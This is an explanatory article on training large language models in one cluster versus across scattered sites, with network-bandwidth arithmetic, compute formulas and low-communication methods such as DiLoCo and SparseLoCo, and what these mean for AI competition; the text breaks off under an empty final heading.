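# Training AI models across scattered machines or in one cluster, and what the difference means for AI competition

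## What single-cluster and distributed training are

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents, are mathematical functions with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Training sets those numbers. Developers repeatedly run text through the model, measure how badly it predicted what came next, and nudge the parameters. This would take one processor years or centuries, so developers spread the job across thousands of specialised chips, mostly NVIDIA's graphics processors (GPUs) or Google's equivalent (TPUs).

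In single-cluster training, also known as dense or centralised training, all the chips are at one site and connected by a very fast network. In distributed training, the chips are spread across several sites, and the links between sites are much slower than the links within one. Frontier-scale models, which use about as much computing as the largest training runs of their time, have mostly been trained in single clusters. Few organisations can build a cluster that large, so distributed training matters for competition as well as for engineering.

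### One training step

A model reads text as tokens, each about three quarters of an English word on average. Each training step starts with a batch of tokens. *The Life of a Token* (Avesani, Gu and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on the network traffic that training generates, gives a typical batch size of one to ten million. In the forward pass, the batch goes through the model's layers in order, and the last layer gives a probability for every possible next token. The loss measures the error in those probabilities compared with the real next token. The backward pass then works from the last layer to the first and computes the gradient, a list of numbers, one per parameter, that shows how changing each parameter would affect the loss. Finally, the optimiser, a fixed update rule, shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and the next step starts from the new values.

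Avesani and colleagues trained a GPT-2-sized model, with about 128 million parameters, on one NVIDIA L40S chip, processing 105,000 tokens a second. They roughly estimate that training a model ten times larger on a trillion tokens would take one chip more than three years. Memory is an even tighter limit. A model with 100 billion parameters takes up 200 gigabytes at two bytes each, and training needs four to ten times that for gradients, optimiser states and intermediate results. A single chip holds tens of gigabytes, or sometimes hundreds.

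So the work has to be split across many chips and their results combined. Suppose each of several sites holds a replica, a full copy of the model, and computes a gradient from its own share of the batch. If each replica applied only its own gradient, the copies would differ slightly after one step and drift further apart with every step after that. In ordinary training, the replicas therefore average their gradients and all apply the same update. This exchange is called synchronisation, and one slow replica can hold up all the others.

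Exchanging data between machines slows training even on a small scale. Avesani and colleagues connected seven single-GPU machines with links of 10 gigabits per second and found that they trained only 4.7 times as fast as one machine, because they spent about a quarter of each step exchanging data. Modern clusters are subject to the same effect, though their networks are far better and these figures do not apply to them. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025), a paper on what these methods mean for AI governance, gives an illustrative case of training over the internet in which each batch takes four seconds to compute and sixty seconds to exchange, so the chips do useful work 6.25% of the time. Training this way would be uneconomic, and most of the interest in distributed training comes from newer methods that synchronise less often or send less data.

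### How the work divides

There are four common ways to split a run across chips.

- Data parallelism gives each replica the whole model and a different part of the batch.
- Pipeline parallelism splits the model by layers, so that each chip holds a few consecutive layers and passes its intermediate results, the activations, to the next chip.
- Tensor parallelism splits the matrix multiplications inside each layer among several chips.
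- Expert parallelism is for mixture-of-experts models, whose layers contain many alternative sub-networks ("experts") and a router that sends each token to one or a few of them; different chips hold different experts.

The different ways of splitting training across chips put very different loads on the network. The table uses worked examples from Avesani and colleagues for a GPT-2-sized model on eight chips. A mini-batch is the part of a batch that a chip can process at once.

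| Split | What the chips exchange | How often | Size in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| By data | Gradients | Once per update | 256 MB |
| By layers | Activations one way, their gradients the other | Once each way per mini-batch | 50 MB each way |
| Within layers | Activations, among the whole group | Four times per layer and mini-batch | 50 MB each time |
| By experts | Activations, to the chip with the right expert and back | Four times per expert layer and mini-batch | 44 MB sent per chip each time |

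Splitting within layers needs the fastest links. In the example, chips must exchange data every 1.5 milliseconds during the forward pass, and the next calculation cannot start until they do. Gradient exchanges can tolerate more delay. *How to Parallelize a Transformer for Training*, a chapter of the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*, explains that a chip can send the gradients for one layer while it is still computing those for another. Expert parallelism is almost as demanding as splitting within layers. *HybridEP* (2025), a paper that tries to extend it across data centres, says that nearly all current use is inside high-performance computing clusters because the traffic is heavy and frequent.

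Large runs combine several splits. They usually keep tensor parallelism inside one server, where the links are best, and divide the work between servers by layers and by data. A distributed run extends the same logic outwards, and most of those attempted over the internet split only by data between sites. (Some groups have also made the split by layers work at modest sizes.)

That choice requires more hardware at each site, because every site must hold a full replica of the model. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a 72-billion-parameter model trained over ordinary internet connections, with up to 20 contributors in each round. Each contributor, or peer, needed at least eight NVIDIA B200 chips. Macrocosmos, which developed another such model, estimates in its blog post *Orion-100B* that this costs roughly $50 an hour per peer, and objects that almost no one can join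 on those terms. Macrocosmos has its own approach to promote, but under a pure data split, the smallest peer's memory does limit the size of the model.

### One cluster, several sites, many owners

Two questions separate the arrangements: how many places the chips are in, and how many parties own them.

Single-cluster training takes place at one site, normally with one owner. Kryś and colleagues give xAI's Grok 3 as an example. Multi-data-centre training is distributed training by one organisation across several large sites, usually linked by dedicated optical fibre. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and Google's Gemini 1.5 were trained this way, though neither company has published the distances between its sites. Decentralised training runs over the internet on machines with many owners. Examples include Covenant-72B and the earlier INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model from the start-up Prime Intellect.

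The distinction between the last two comes from Kryś and colleagues, who complained that people kept conflating them in policy discussions. They call the one-owner case "distributed training". Here that term covers both cases, since both have to cope with slow links, and the longer name refers only to the one-owner case.

A large company trains across several sites mainly because it is hard to get enough electricity in one place. The biggest runs drew well over 100 megawatts in 2025, and Kryś and colleagues cite projections that reach 5 gigawatts or more by 2030. Contributors to a decentralised run, by contrast, pool their machines because none of them has enough alone.

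Other writers use these terms differently. Engineers, including Avesani and colleagues, call any run on more than one chip "distributed", even if all the chips are in one building. Transformer's news analysis *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* uses "decentralized" for a run that a company spreads over its own data centres. The meaning of a claim that "decentralised training works" therefore depends on who owned the machines and how they were connected.

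Ownership is also a safer test than the absence of a coordinator. Kryś and colleagues include that absence in their definition of decentralised training, but they concede that no protocol had fully achieved it by 2025. INTELLECT-1 admitted only approved participants. Covenant-72B was trained on machines with many owners, but a small team still directed the run. Anyone with the hardware could apply, but a program called a validator scored each peer's contribution and chose which ones to use in each round. The developers also lowered a learning rate late in the run when progress stalled.

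### Two meanings of "dense"

"Dense training" means training on a cluster of many chips packed closely together on a fast network. "Dense model" is an unrelated term for a model that uses all its parameters on every token, unlike a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some. Covenant-72B is a dense model, but its training was highly distributed.

Using a mixture-of-experts model also affects training over slow links. The computing per token depends on the active parameters, but memory use and the size of the full gradient that replicas exchange depend on all the parameters. A model with a trillion parameters that uses 50 billion per token needs about as much computing per token as a dense model with 50 billion, but a synchronisation involves up to twenty times as many numbers.

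### Two ways to count compute

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations in a training run, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). Some laws use it to determine which models are subject to extra requirements. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre, describes two ways to calculate it, one based on the model and the other on the hardware.

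The first formula is

**training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens**

Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the method notes of a research group that tracks AI models, explains where the six comes from. The forward pass takes about two operations per parameter for each token, a multiplication and an addition. The backward pass takes about twice as many, which brings the total to six. For a mixture-of-experts model, only the active parameters count. If the run goes through its data more than once, the tokens are counted each time.

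Covenant-72B has 72 billion parameters and read about 1.1 trillion tokens:

6 × (7.2 × 10¹⁰) × (1.1 × 10¹²) ≈ 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, or 4.8e23 in the usual shorthand.

By comparison, Epoch AI estimates that Grok 3, released in February 2025, was the first model in its records trained with more than 1e26 FLOP. That is at least 200 times as much compute.

The second formula starts from the machines:

**training compute ≈ chips × peak speed × utilisation × time**

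Peak speed is the maximum FLOP per second that a chip's manufacturer lists, and utilisation is the fraction of it that a run achieves. Epoch AI gives 30–50% as typical for large runs, because chips spend time waiting for memory and the network. Sevilla, Heim and colleagues suggest assuming 30% for language models when no better estimate is available.

Together, the two formulas give an estimate of how long a training run will take. How To Scale Your Model applies them to Meta's Llama 3 70B. Training 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 6.3e24 FLOP, which 18,823 of Google's TPU v5p chips, each with a peak of 4.59e14 FLOP per second, would finish in about 17 days at 50% utilisation. Covenant-72B was much slower, taking roughly 80 days on about 135 chips. This estimate is based on the average number of contributing peers (16.9), the tokens each processed and the length of a round,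 and the chip count assumes that every peer brought the minimum of eight. Each chip would then have averaged about 5e14 useful FLOP per second.

Lidin and colleagues report a "compute utilization" of about 94.5% in that paper. This is the share of time that peers spent computing instead of communicating, 20 minutes out of every 21 or so. It is not a fraction of peak speed, so it does not belong in the formula.

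Distributed training can raise the cost in both formulas. Waiting on slow links lowers utilisation, so the same run needs more chips or more days. If infrequent synchronisation also means the model learns less from each token, the run needs more tokens to reach the same quality.

### The question for competition

If a frontier-scale model has to be trained in one huge cluster, only the few organisations that can pay for such a site and find power for it can compete. If scattered chips are good enough, mid-sized firms, groups of states and perhaps open networks might compete too. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimated that the largest data centres each held less than 2% of the world's AI computing power, so the scattered chips do exist.

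Distributed training might not help more developers compete. As Kryś and colleagues point out, these methods change how a developer can use its chips but don't reduce the number it needs, and the largest companies can adopt any method that works. Multi-data-centre training could even strengthen those companies by freeing them from the power limit at any one site. According to research cited by Transformer, only around a dozen companies own data centres that could supply a frontier run, even counting several locations together. Decentralised training is the arrangement that could bring in new developers at the frontier, but gathering enough chips may be a bigger obstacle than the network. Epoch AI judged decentralised training technically feasible at frontier scale but thought its developers were unlikely to collect enough compute this decade.

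Whether a particular company, state or network could do it depends on a series of checks. The order matters because failing an early check makes the later ones irrelevant.

1. Work out the training compute of the target model with the first formula, then use the second to find how many chips would finish it in an acceptable time. Compare the target with today's largest runs, since the frontier keeps moving.
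2. Establish which split of the work would cross between sites, how much data it sends and how often, and whether the available links can carry that.
3. If they cannot, look for a method that reduces the traffic enough, and check the size of model and number of sites on which anyone has tried it.
4. Ask what that method costs in model quality, and add the extra compute needed to make up the loss.
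5. Consider whether the run would survive its own machines: chips that fail, sites of unequal speed and, with many owners, contributors who cheat.
6. Separate the first, long phase of training on text from later reinforcement learning, in which the model generates attempts at tasks and learns from their scores. That phase puts different demands on the links, so an actor might manage one and not the other.
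7. Count the chips that the actor could really commit for the whole period. Chips that it owns, chips that partners have promised and chips that strangers might lend deserve different discounts.
8. Only then ask whether success would change who competes at the frontier, and whether regulators would be able to see the run.

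## Estimating the network that a training run needs

Simple arithmetic shows whether the links between sites can carry a run's traffic. For a run that splits its batches between sites, the estimate has four steps.

1. Multiply the number of parameters by the bytes each gradient number takes up. This gives the size of one exchange.
2. Convert bytes to bits (multiply by eight) and divide by the bandwidth of the link. This gives the time for one exchange.
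3. Multiply by the number of training steps to get the total transfer time.
4. Compare the time for one exchange with the time a site spends computing one step.

If the sites stop computing while they exchange data, a step takes as long as the computation and the exchange combined. If the two overlap perfectly, a step takes only as long as the slower one. Real runs fall in between.

### How fast the links are

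NVIDIA's NVLink connects chips within one server or rack. NVIDIA lists its bandwidth per chip as 900 gigabytes a second for the Hopper generation (which includes the H100), 1,800 for Blackwell and 3,600 for Rubin, the newest. Half of that is available in each direction. Traffic between servers goes through network cards, which are much slower. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* plans one run across 23 sites, using cards that send 400 gigabits a second per Blackwell chip. WWT's *Inside the NVIDIA Rubin Platform* gives 1.6 terabits a second for Rubin.

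Chips have to share the links that leave their building. The oversubscription ratio measures this sharing. At 1:8, the links can carry an eighth of what the chips could send if they all sent at once. In *ScaleAcross Explorer*, Li, Golden and colleagues (2026) report ratios of about 1:3 to 1:8 between the buildings where Meta trains on 100,000 GPUs, and expect 1:8 or worse between regions. Long-distance capacity can still be large. In *Multicluster training*, Lockwood quotes a Microsoft executive who put the capacity of the company's network between AI data centres at up to 400 terabits a second.

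The latencies in the table come from Li and colleagues for Meta's buildings, NVIDIA for distant regions, Epoch AI for the internet, and Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's *Data movement limits to frontier model training* (2024) for the fastest links.

| Link | Bandwidth | Latency |
|---|---|---|
| Chips in one server or rack | 7.2 to 28.8 Tbps per chip, both directions together | About 10 µs for an exchange among eight chips |
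| Servers in one building | 400 Gbps to 1.6 Tbps per chip | 1 µs for a single short hop; up to 40 µs for 99% of messages in a Meta building |
| Buildings tens of kilometres apart | A third to an eighth of what the chips could send | Up to 85 µs for 99% of messages |
| Distant regions | Up to 400 Tbps on Microsoft's network | Often 20 ms or more |
| Home connection | About 60 Mbps upload | Around 100 ms over long distances |

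### An example with 72 billion parameters

A realistic estimate can use the numbers from Covenant-72B, which Lidin and colleagues trained over the internet. Each peer processed 192 sequences of 2,048 tokens per step. With 20 peers, that is about 7.9 million tokens per step, so training on 1.1 trillion tokens takes about 140,000 steps. A peer needed about 40 seconds to compute each step.

If the peers had exchanged full gradients after every step, at 16 bits (two bytes) per number, each exchange would have been 72 billion × 2 bytes = 144 GB, or 1,152 gigabits.

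| Bandwidth | One exchange | Share of time spent computing, without overlap | Transfer time over 140,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 Gbps | 2.9 seconds | 93% | 5 days |
| 25 Gbps | 46 seconds | 46% | 75 days |
| 100 Mbps | 3.2 hours | 0.3% | 51 years |

Computing alone would take about 65 days. A 400 Gbps link would barely slow the run down, and a 25 Gbps link might be tolerable if most of the transfer overlapped with computing. A 100 Mbps link would be far too slow, so Lidin and colleagues compressed their updates and sent them only every 30 steps.

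The 51-year estimate is for sending each gradient once, in one direction. Averaging gradients among many sites takes longer. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph show that when N participants average their gradients, each must receive about 2(N − 1)/N times the size of one gradient, because it first collects pieces to add up and then the finished averages. This factor is 1 for two sites and 1.9 for 20, so with 20 sites the estimate would rise from 51 years to 97.

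Assuming a single 400 Gbps link is far too pessimistic for a real cluster, where thousands of such links work in parallel. Each chip typically holds a slice of the model and exchanges only that slice with the matching chips in other copies of the model. If eight chips divide up the 72-billion-parameter gradient, each sends 18 GB over its own link and the exchange takes 0.36 seconds. Epoch AI calculates that a rack of 72 Blackwell chips can send 28.8 terabits a second, and a 300-megawatt site with 1,530 racks about 44 petabits (44,000 terabits). A large site's chips can therefore send far more than the fibre leaving the site is likely to carry, so the estimate should use the capacity between sites.

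### Epoch AI's 5,000 years

In an article on decentralised training over the internet, Epoch AI made a similar estimate for a much larger model trained over home connections. It calculated that a model with 671 billion parameters, similar to the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, would take about 5,000 years to train at 60 Mbps if the machines exchanged full gradients at every step.

The calculation assumes 14.8 trillion tokens in batches of 63 million, which makes about 235,000 updates. It uses 32-bit gradients and counts both upload and download traffic. Under these assumptions, each update takes about eight days.

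Epoch AI's figure is roughly a hundred times the 51 years above, entirely because its inputs differ. The model has nine times as many parameters, the run has 1.7 times as many steps, and the link is slower. Using 32-bit gradients and counting traffic in both directions multiplies the time by another four. With 16-bit gradients and one-way traffic, the figure would be about 1,300 years, which is still impractical.

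Epoch AI also estimated the largest model that could synchronise within an acceptable delay. At 60 Mbps, a model that synchronises within ten minutes can have about 600 million parameters. Even a 10 Gbps business connection doesn't help much if the exchange has to finish within a second, because the limit is then 560 million parameters.

### Common mistakes

The easiest mistake is to confuse bits with bytes, which changes the estimate by a factor of eight. Manufacturers usually quote network cards in bits and NVLink in bytes, often in the same table. StorageReview's *NVIDIA Launches Vera Rubin Architecture at CES 2026* lists Rubin's network card at 1.6 terabytes a second, but the correct figure is 1.6 terabits.

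Average traffic is also a poor guide to the bandwidth a run needs, because gradient exchanges come in bursts. In the 72-billion-parameter example, a 400 Gbps link is busy for about 3 seconds in every 43, so its average traffic is only 27 Gbps. On a 27 Gbps link, each exchange would take 43 seconds, and if computation paused during each exchange, the run would take almost twice as long.

Estimates can also err in the opposite direction, by assuming that a link always delivers its rated peak speed. Li and colleagues found that Meta's links between regions lost packets at more than 20 times the rate of links inside a building. In their tests on long spools of fibre, a 2 GB exchange among 16 GPUs needed manual tuning at distances beyond 100 km.

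Home connections often download much faster than they upload, and a peer has to do both. In *Distributed Deep Learning In Open Collaborations*, Diskin, Bukhtiyarov and colleagues (2021) therefore set separate upload and download limits for each volunteer's machine. In their model, the group can update no faster than its slowest member can collect the full averaged gradient. They warn that in systems designed for identical machines, one participant with a poor connection can slow training by orders of magnitude. An estimate for an open network should therefore use the upload speed of the slowest peer the network will admit, unless the software can avoid routing data through that peer.

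### When latency matters

Latency is a delay on every message, however small. It matters much more when a run sends many messages one after another than when it sends a few large ones. Part of the delay comes from distance, since light takes about 5 microseconds to travel a kilometre through optical fibre. Epoch AI researcher Ege Erdil told Transformer that each connection along the route also adds a fixed delay.

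Latency can add very little to training time when sites exchange gradients once per step. Epoch AI's plan for such a run connects 23 sites over a 4,800 km fibre network. The hypothetical model has 72 trillion parameters and uses 4 trillion of them per token. Each batch takes about 4.8 seconds to compute, and the exchange takes about 220 milliseconds, including 24 milliseconds of latency. Over the run's 1.8 million steps, latency adds up to about 12 hours in 100 days.

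The plan's most demanding requirement is a bandwidth of 6 petabits a second between neighbouring sites, 15 times the figure Microsoft gave for its network.

Splitting the work within layers is much more sensitive to latency. With four exchanges per layer, an 80-layer model like Covenant-72B needs about 320 exchanges, one after another, for every mini-batch. These add about 3 milliseconds if each takes 10 microseconds, but 6.4 seconds if each takes 20 milliseconds. Extra bandwidth would not shorten that delay.

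Latency can also slow gradient exchanges if the software cuts them into small pieces. Li and colleagues simulated groups of 1,024 GPUs that passed gradients around a ring, so each message carried only a small part. When they raised the latency between buildings to a millisecond, training steps took several times longer. If a sender waits for each message to arrive before sending the next, its throughput cannot exceed message size divided by latency. An 8 MB message takes 2.5 milliseconds to cross 500 km of fibre, which limits such a sender to 26 Gbps, even on a much faster link.

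### Splitting by layers instead of by batch

The estimate so far applies to sites that split the batch and exchange gradients. Sites that split the model by layers exchange activations instead, and the size of these depends on different things. In each step, the data crossing one boundary between sites is

**activation traffic, each way ≈ tokens in the batch × model width × bytes per number**

Width is the length of the list of numbers that represents each token inside the model. Covenant-72B has a width of 8,192, so a batch of 7.9 million tokens would send about 129 GB of activations forwards and the same amount of data back. That is close to the 144 GB for a gradient, but a larger batch would increase the activations and leave the gradient the same size. Adding experts to a mixture-of-experts model makes the gradient larger without increasing the activations.

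Sites can transfer much of the gradient data while they compute, but a site cannot start on a mini-batch until that mini-batch's activations arrive.

Li and colleagues compared splitting by batch with splitting by layers when training a 17-billion-parameter dense model on 64 H100s. They found little difference until the oversubscription ratio reached 1:4. Beyond that, splitting by batch was faster, by 28% at 1:16. When they cut the batch from 176 sequences to fewer than 88, splitting by layers was faster. It was also faster for a 40-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model with 128 experts, by 49% at 1:16. The tests were small, but their results match the arithmetic. In simulations of a dense model on 100,000 GPUs, splitting by layers was at most 6.6% slower, so the choice may matter less at that scale than the small tests suggest. Meta splits by batch between buildings.

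### Why larger models can need less network

Larger models can need less communication relative to computing when they are split by layers. Ryabinin, Dettmers and colleagues (2023) call this the square-cube law in *SWARM Parallelism*. Multiplying two n × n matrices takes about n³ operations, but the result sent to the next machine has n² numbers. If n doubles, the machine does eight times as much computing and sends four times as much data. In a language model with a fixed batch, doubling the width roughly quadruples the computing in most layers and doubles the activations to be sent.

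They tested this by placing 12 layers on 12 single-GPU servers connected at 500 Mbps. With the layers of a small model, the GPUs were busy only 18% of the time. With layers as wide as those of GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter model from 2020, they were busy 82% of the time. Adding 100 milliseconds of latency, roughly the delay between continents, reduced this to 60%.

These results are encouraging for slow networks, but they come from NVIDIA V100s, a much older type of GPU. By Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's figures, an H100 server computes about eight times as fast. A faster chip would finish each layer sooner, but the data would take just as long to cross the same link, so the chip would be idle for a much larger share of the time.

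In *Decentralized Training Looms*, an essay for Pluralis, a start-up that develops decentralised training, Long (2024) argues that this approach could already train models with trillions of parameters if developers made them very deep. But making a model deeper, unlike making it wider, reduces the data sent per unit of computing only if each machine runs more layers between messages, which requires more memory. If each new layer goes on a new machine instead, the data sent grows as fast as the computing, and every token has to pass through a longer chain of slow links.

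Splitting by batch gets no such benefit from larger models. The computing and the gradient both grow in proportion to the number of parameters, so the size of a dense model cancels out. Computing takes 6 FLOP per parameter for each token, and a 16-bit gradient takes 16 bits per parameter. The exchange therefore takes as long as the computing when

**bandwidth in bits per second ≈ (16 ÷ 6) × useful FLOP per second at the site ÷ tokens the site reads per step**

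For a Covenant-72B peer, with about 4.25e15 useful FLOP per second and 393,000 tokens per step, this gives 29 gigabits per second. A site with 100,000 chips of the same speed, processing 10 million tokens per step, would need about 14 terabits per second. If the exchange did not overlap with computing and had to take only 5% as long, the site would need 20 times as much. A mixture-of-experts model also multiplies the requirement by its ratio of total to active parameters.

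The formula also shows that a site needs less bandwidth if it processes more tokens per step. But once the total tokens per step exceed what researchers call the critical batch size, extra tokens do little to improve each update, so the run wastes computing.

### Single clusters have limits too

The critical batch size also limits training in a single cluster. When more chips share a batch, each chip does less arithmetic, but the amount of data it moves does not shrink as quickly. Larger models also need more tokens. Unless the batch grows to match, the run needs more steps, and each step has to finish sooner to meet the same deadline.

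Erdil and Schneider-Joseph built a theoretical model of these effects in 2024. They projected that a three-month run of a dense model on H100s could scale efficiently up to about 2e28 FLOP, around 40 times the compute that Epoch AI attributes to Grok 4, xAI's 2025 model. Larger runs would still be possible, but chips would achieve less than 80% of the utilisation that one chip can sustain alone, and more chip time would be wasted as runs grew.

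A harder limit comes from latency. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* derives it from a model with N parameters that trains on 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for using compute efficiently. With B tokens per batch, the run has 20N/B steps. Each step includes at least four exchanges per layer that must happen in sequence, two on the way forward and two on the way back. The run can finish in time only if

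**N ≤ training time × B ÷ (80 × layers × latency)**

With three months of training, 4 million tokens per batch, 120 layers and 9 microseconds per exchange, the largest model that can be trained has about 400 trillion parameters and takes about 2e31 FLOP. Adding chips would not raise this limit. Developers split individual layers only among chips in the same cluster because, if those exchanges crossed between regions at 20 milliseconds each, the same formula would give a maximum of about 180 billion parameters.

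The 2e28 FLOP figure is a projection from 2024, and it depends heavily on how fast batch sizes can grow. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assumed that the critical batch size rises with the cube root of the number of parameters. When they used a faster rate published by the Chinese company DeepSeek, the ceiling rose to 3e33 FLOP, which they considered rather optimistic. Epoch AI tried another estimate, from a paper that came out days before theirs, and got 3e30 FLOP.

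Later work also departs from the original assumptions. Epoch AI's 23-site plan is for a training run of 5e28 FLOP, above the 2024 ceiling, with 1.1 billion tokens per batch. That batch size is extrapolated from 2025 research, and the plan assumes that each data centre can coordinate its own chips at 30% utilisation, so it does not test the earlier model directly.

The 2024 projection assumed servers of eight H100s, but NVLink now connects 72 chips in a rack. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph calculated that connecting a whole cluster at NVLink speeds would raise the ceiling to 4e29 FLOP, so the newer racks probably raise it somewhat. The 2e28 figure is therefore better treated as a cautious estimate of where H100 clusters become inefficient than as a barrier to larger runs. Spreading a run over more sites would not remove the underlying constraint, because in ordinary training all the sites still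 share one batch.

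## Choosing a method that sends less data between sites

Over a 100 Mbps link, the 72-billion-parameter run in the last section would spend 51 years exchanging full gradients. Replicas can cut that time by synchronising less often, sending fewer bits each time or exchanging with fewer partners. None of this helps sites too small to hold a whole replica, which have to split the model by layers and compress the activations they send each other.

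### DiLoCo: many steps between exchanges

Most current methods build on DiLoCo, short for Distributed Low-Communication training. Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, developed it at Google DeepMind from federated averaging, an older way to train a shared model on separate devices. One round with M replicas goes like this:

1. Every replica starts from the same shared parameters, θ.
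2. Each replica trains alone for H inner steps on its own share of the data, using AdamW, the usual optimiser for language models. Replica m ends up with parameters θₘ.
3. Each replica works out its pseudo-gradient, the total change it made: **Δₘ = θ − θₘ**
4. The replicas exchange and average their pseudo-gradients: **Δ = (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δ_M) ÷ M**
5. An outer optimiser updates the shared parameters with Nesterov momentum, which carries part of the earlier updates forward: **v ← βv + Δ**, then **θ ← θ − α(Δ + βv)**

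Here v is a running sum that starts at zero, α is the outer learning rate, and β sets how much of the previous v to keep. Douillard and colleagues settled on α = 0.7 and β = 0.9. With α = 1 and β = 0, the new parameters would be the average of the replicas.

If a parameter starts the first round at 1.00, and one replica moves it to 0.90 and another to 0.94, their pseudo-gradients are 0.10 and 0.06, which average 0.08. Plain averaging would set the parameter to 0.92. With momentum, the update is 0.7 × (0.08 + 0.9 × 0.08) ≈ 0.106, which takes the parameter to about 0.894. This moves it further in the direction both replicas moved it than plain averaging would.

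Only the averaging in step 4 uses the slow links between sites. Each message is as large as an ordinary gradient, but the replicas send one only every H steps. Chips within a site still exchange data at every step over their own fast network.

In the main 2023 experiment, eight replicas of a 150-million-parameter model started from 24,000 steps of ordinary training, then ran for 128 rounds, synchronising every 500 steps. The final model had a perplexity of 15.02 (a measure of prediction error, where lower is better). Ordinary data-parallel training with the same compute and data reached 15.30, but exchanged data 500 times as often. Douillard and colleagues also tried models with 60 million and 400 million parameters, and in both cases eight replicas beat one replica that trained for the same number of steps on an eighth of the data, though all three models were very small even for 2023.

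Prime Intellect later used DiLoCo for the 10-billion-parameter INTELLECT-1, with 8-bit values and H = 100. According to Lidin and colleagues, its sites computed for about 38 minutes per round and then took 8.3 minutes on average to synchronise. With 14 sites, that works out at roughly 300 Mbps per site. The chips were idle while the sites synchronised, because in DiLoCo's original design the replicas send everything at once and wait for the result.

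### Streaming DiLoCo: smaller bursts and less waiting

Douillard, Donchev and colleagues (2025), in *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication*, made three changes to deal with this.

First, replicas synchronise the model in fragments of three layers each. They still synchronise each fragment every H steps, but they do so at different times for different fragments. With H = 100 and only two fragments, the replicas would exchange one at steps 100, 200 and 300 and the other at steps 150, 250 and 350.

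Second, the replicas keep training while a fragment is in transit. When the averaged fragment arrives, a step or more late, each replica blends it with its own newer version, typically weighting the two equally. Delays of up to ten steps raised the loss by less than 0.2%, but Douillard and colleagues saw little gain in speed beyond five steps and recommend going no higher.

Third, the replicas send each value in 4 bits, one for the sign and three for an exponent, so every value sent is plus or minus a power of two. The receiving replica adds the values in 32-bit precision so that rounding errors do not build up in the sum.

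These changes affect total traffic and peak traffic differently.

| Change | Total data over the run | Data in one burst |
|---|---|---|
| Synchronise every H steps instead of every step | Falls by a factor of H | No change |
| Synchronise in fragments | No change | Falls by the number of fragments |
| Keep training during the exchange | No change | No change, but the link has longer to carry it |
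| Send 4-bit values instead of 16-bit | Falls fourfold | Falls fourfold |

Douillard and colleagues trained a one-billion-parameter model on 25 billion tokens with two replicas, using both ordinary training and Streaming DiLoCo. Ordinary training exchanged 441 terabytes and Streaming DiLoCo exchanged 1.1 terabytes, about 400 times less. That matches a hundredfold saving from synchronizing every 100 steps (H = 100) and a fourfold saving from using fewer bits for each value. Splitting the model into fragments did not reduce the total, but it made each burst eight times smaller because each fragment had three of the model's 24 layers.

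Peak traffic matters most to a company that leases fibre, because it pays for the capacity even when the line is idle. A contributor whose home connection is already busy all day gains nothing from smaller bursts and needs a method that sends less data in total.

In simulations, Streaming DiLoCo kept chips computing 95% of the time on links of 1 to 5 Gbps, for models with 1 billion to 100 billion parameters. Ordinary training needed 100 to 300 Gbps. The simulations ignored limits inside each site, and the largest model that Douillard and colleagues actually trained had 4 billion parameters.

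By the last section's formula, a site with 100,000 chips needs about 14 terabits per second of bandwidth to other sites if it exchanges gradients at every step. If a 400-fold saving holds at that scale, it would cut the requirement to 35 Gbps, or up to 70 Gbps when many sites average together, which a single 400 Gbps link could carry.

DiLoCo needs more memory because each replica keeps a copy of the last shared parameters and the running sum v, which together add about two-thirds to the memory for parameters and optimiser. Streaming DiLoCo can keep most of this extra data in the server's ordinary memory and load one fragment at a time onto the chips. For a 100-billion-parameter model, Douillard and colleagues estimate the extra chip memory at about 2%.

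### SparseLoCo: sending only the largest changes

Even at 4 bits per value, a pseudo-gradient for 72 billion parameters is 36 GB. SparseLoCo, the method behind Covenant-72B, reduces this much further by leaving out most of the values. Sarfi, Thérien and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining*, describe how it works. After its H inner steps, replica m adds its pseudo-gradient to a store of changes that it has not yet sent, eₘ:

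**eₘ ← βeₘ + Δₘ**

It then picks out the largest values in each block of 4,096, rounds them to 2 bits and sends them. Call this message sₘ. Whatever it did not send stays in the store for later rounds:

**eₘ ← eₘ − sₘ**

Finally, every replica averages all the messages and applies the result:

**θ ← θ − α × (s₁ + s₂ + … + s_M) ÷ M**

Covenant-72B used β = 0.95 and, for most of the run, α = 1. Carrying the remainder forward, called error feedback, means that small but steady changes are eventually sent. Suppose one parameter changes by 0.3 every round and the replica sends only values above 0.8. The stored value goes from 0.3 to 0.585 and then to 0.856, so the replica sends it in the third round.

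This scheme has no outer momentum. When Sarfi and colleagues simply added the selection of large values to DiLoCo, the results were poor, and they suspect that momentum kept amplifying the few values that were sent. The store of unsent changes seems to have much the same effect as momentum, since it also accumulates past updates. Choosing values at random instead of by size worked much worse.

Lidin and colleagues kept 64 values from each block of 4,096 for Covenant-72B. The receiver also has to know where each value belongs, and it takes 12 bits to specify one of 4,096 positions (2¹² = 4,096). The saving follows directly:

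- Compressed block: 64 × (2 + 12) = 896 bits
- The same block in 32-bit values: 4,096 × 32 = 131,072 bits
- Ratio: 131,072 ÷ 896 ≈ 146

The saving is 73-fold compared with the 16-bit values used in the last section's example, and about 18-fold compared with the 4-bit values of Streaming DiLoCo.

The positions take up six times as much space as the values. In theory, 7.36 bits per position would be enough, which would make the whole message a third smaller. Lidin and colleagues kept using 12 bits per position because the more efficient encoding they tried was too slow. Sarfi and colleagues have since designed an encoding that comes within about 7% of the theoretical minimum and adds negligible delay.

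Sarfi and colleagues combined SparseLoCo with Streaming DiLoCo, splitting a one-billion-parameter model into three parts and synchronising them in turn. The total data sent per round stayed at 35 MB, but the most sent at once fell to 11.7 MB.

### The 72-billion-parameter run, continued

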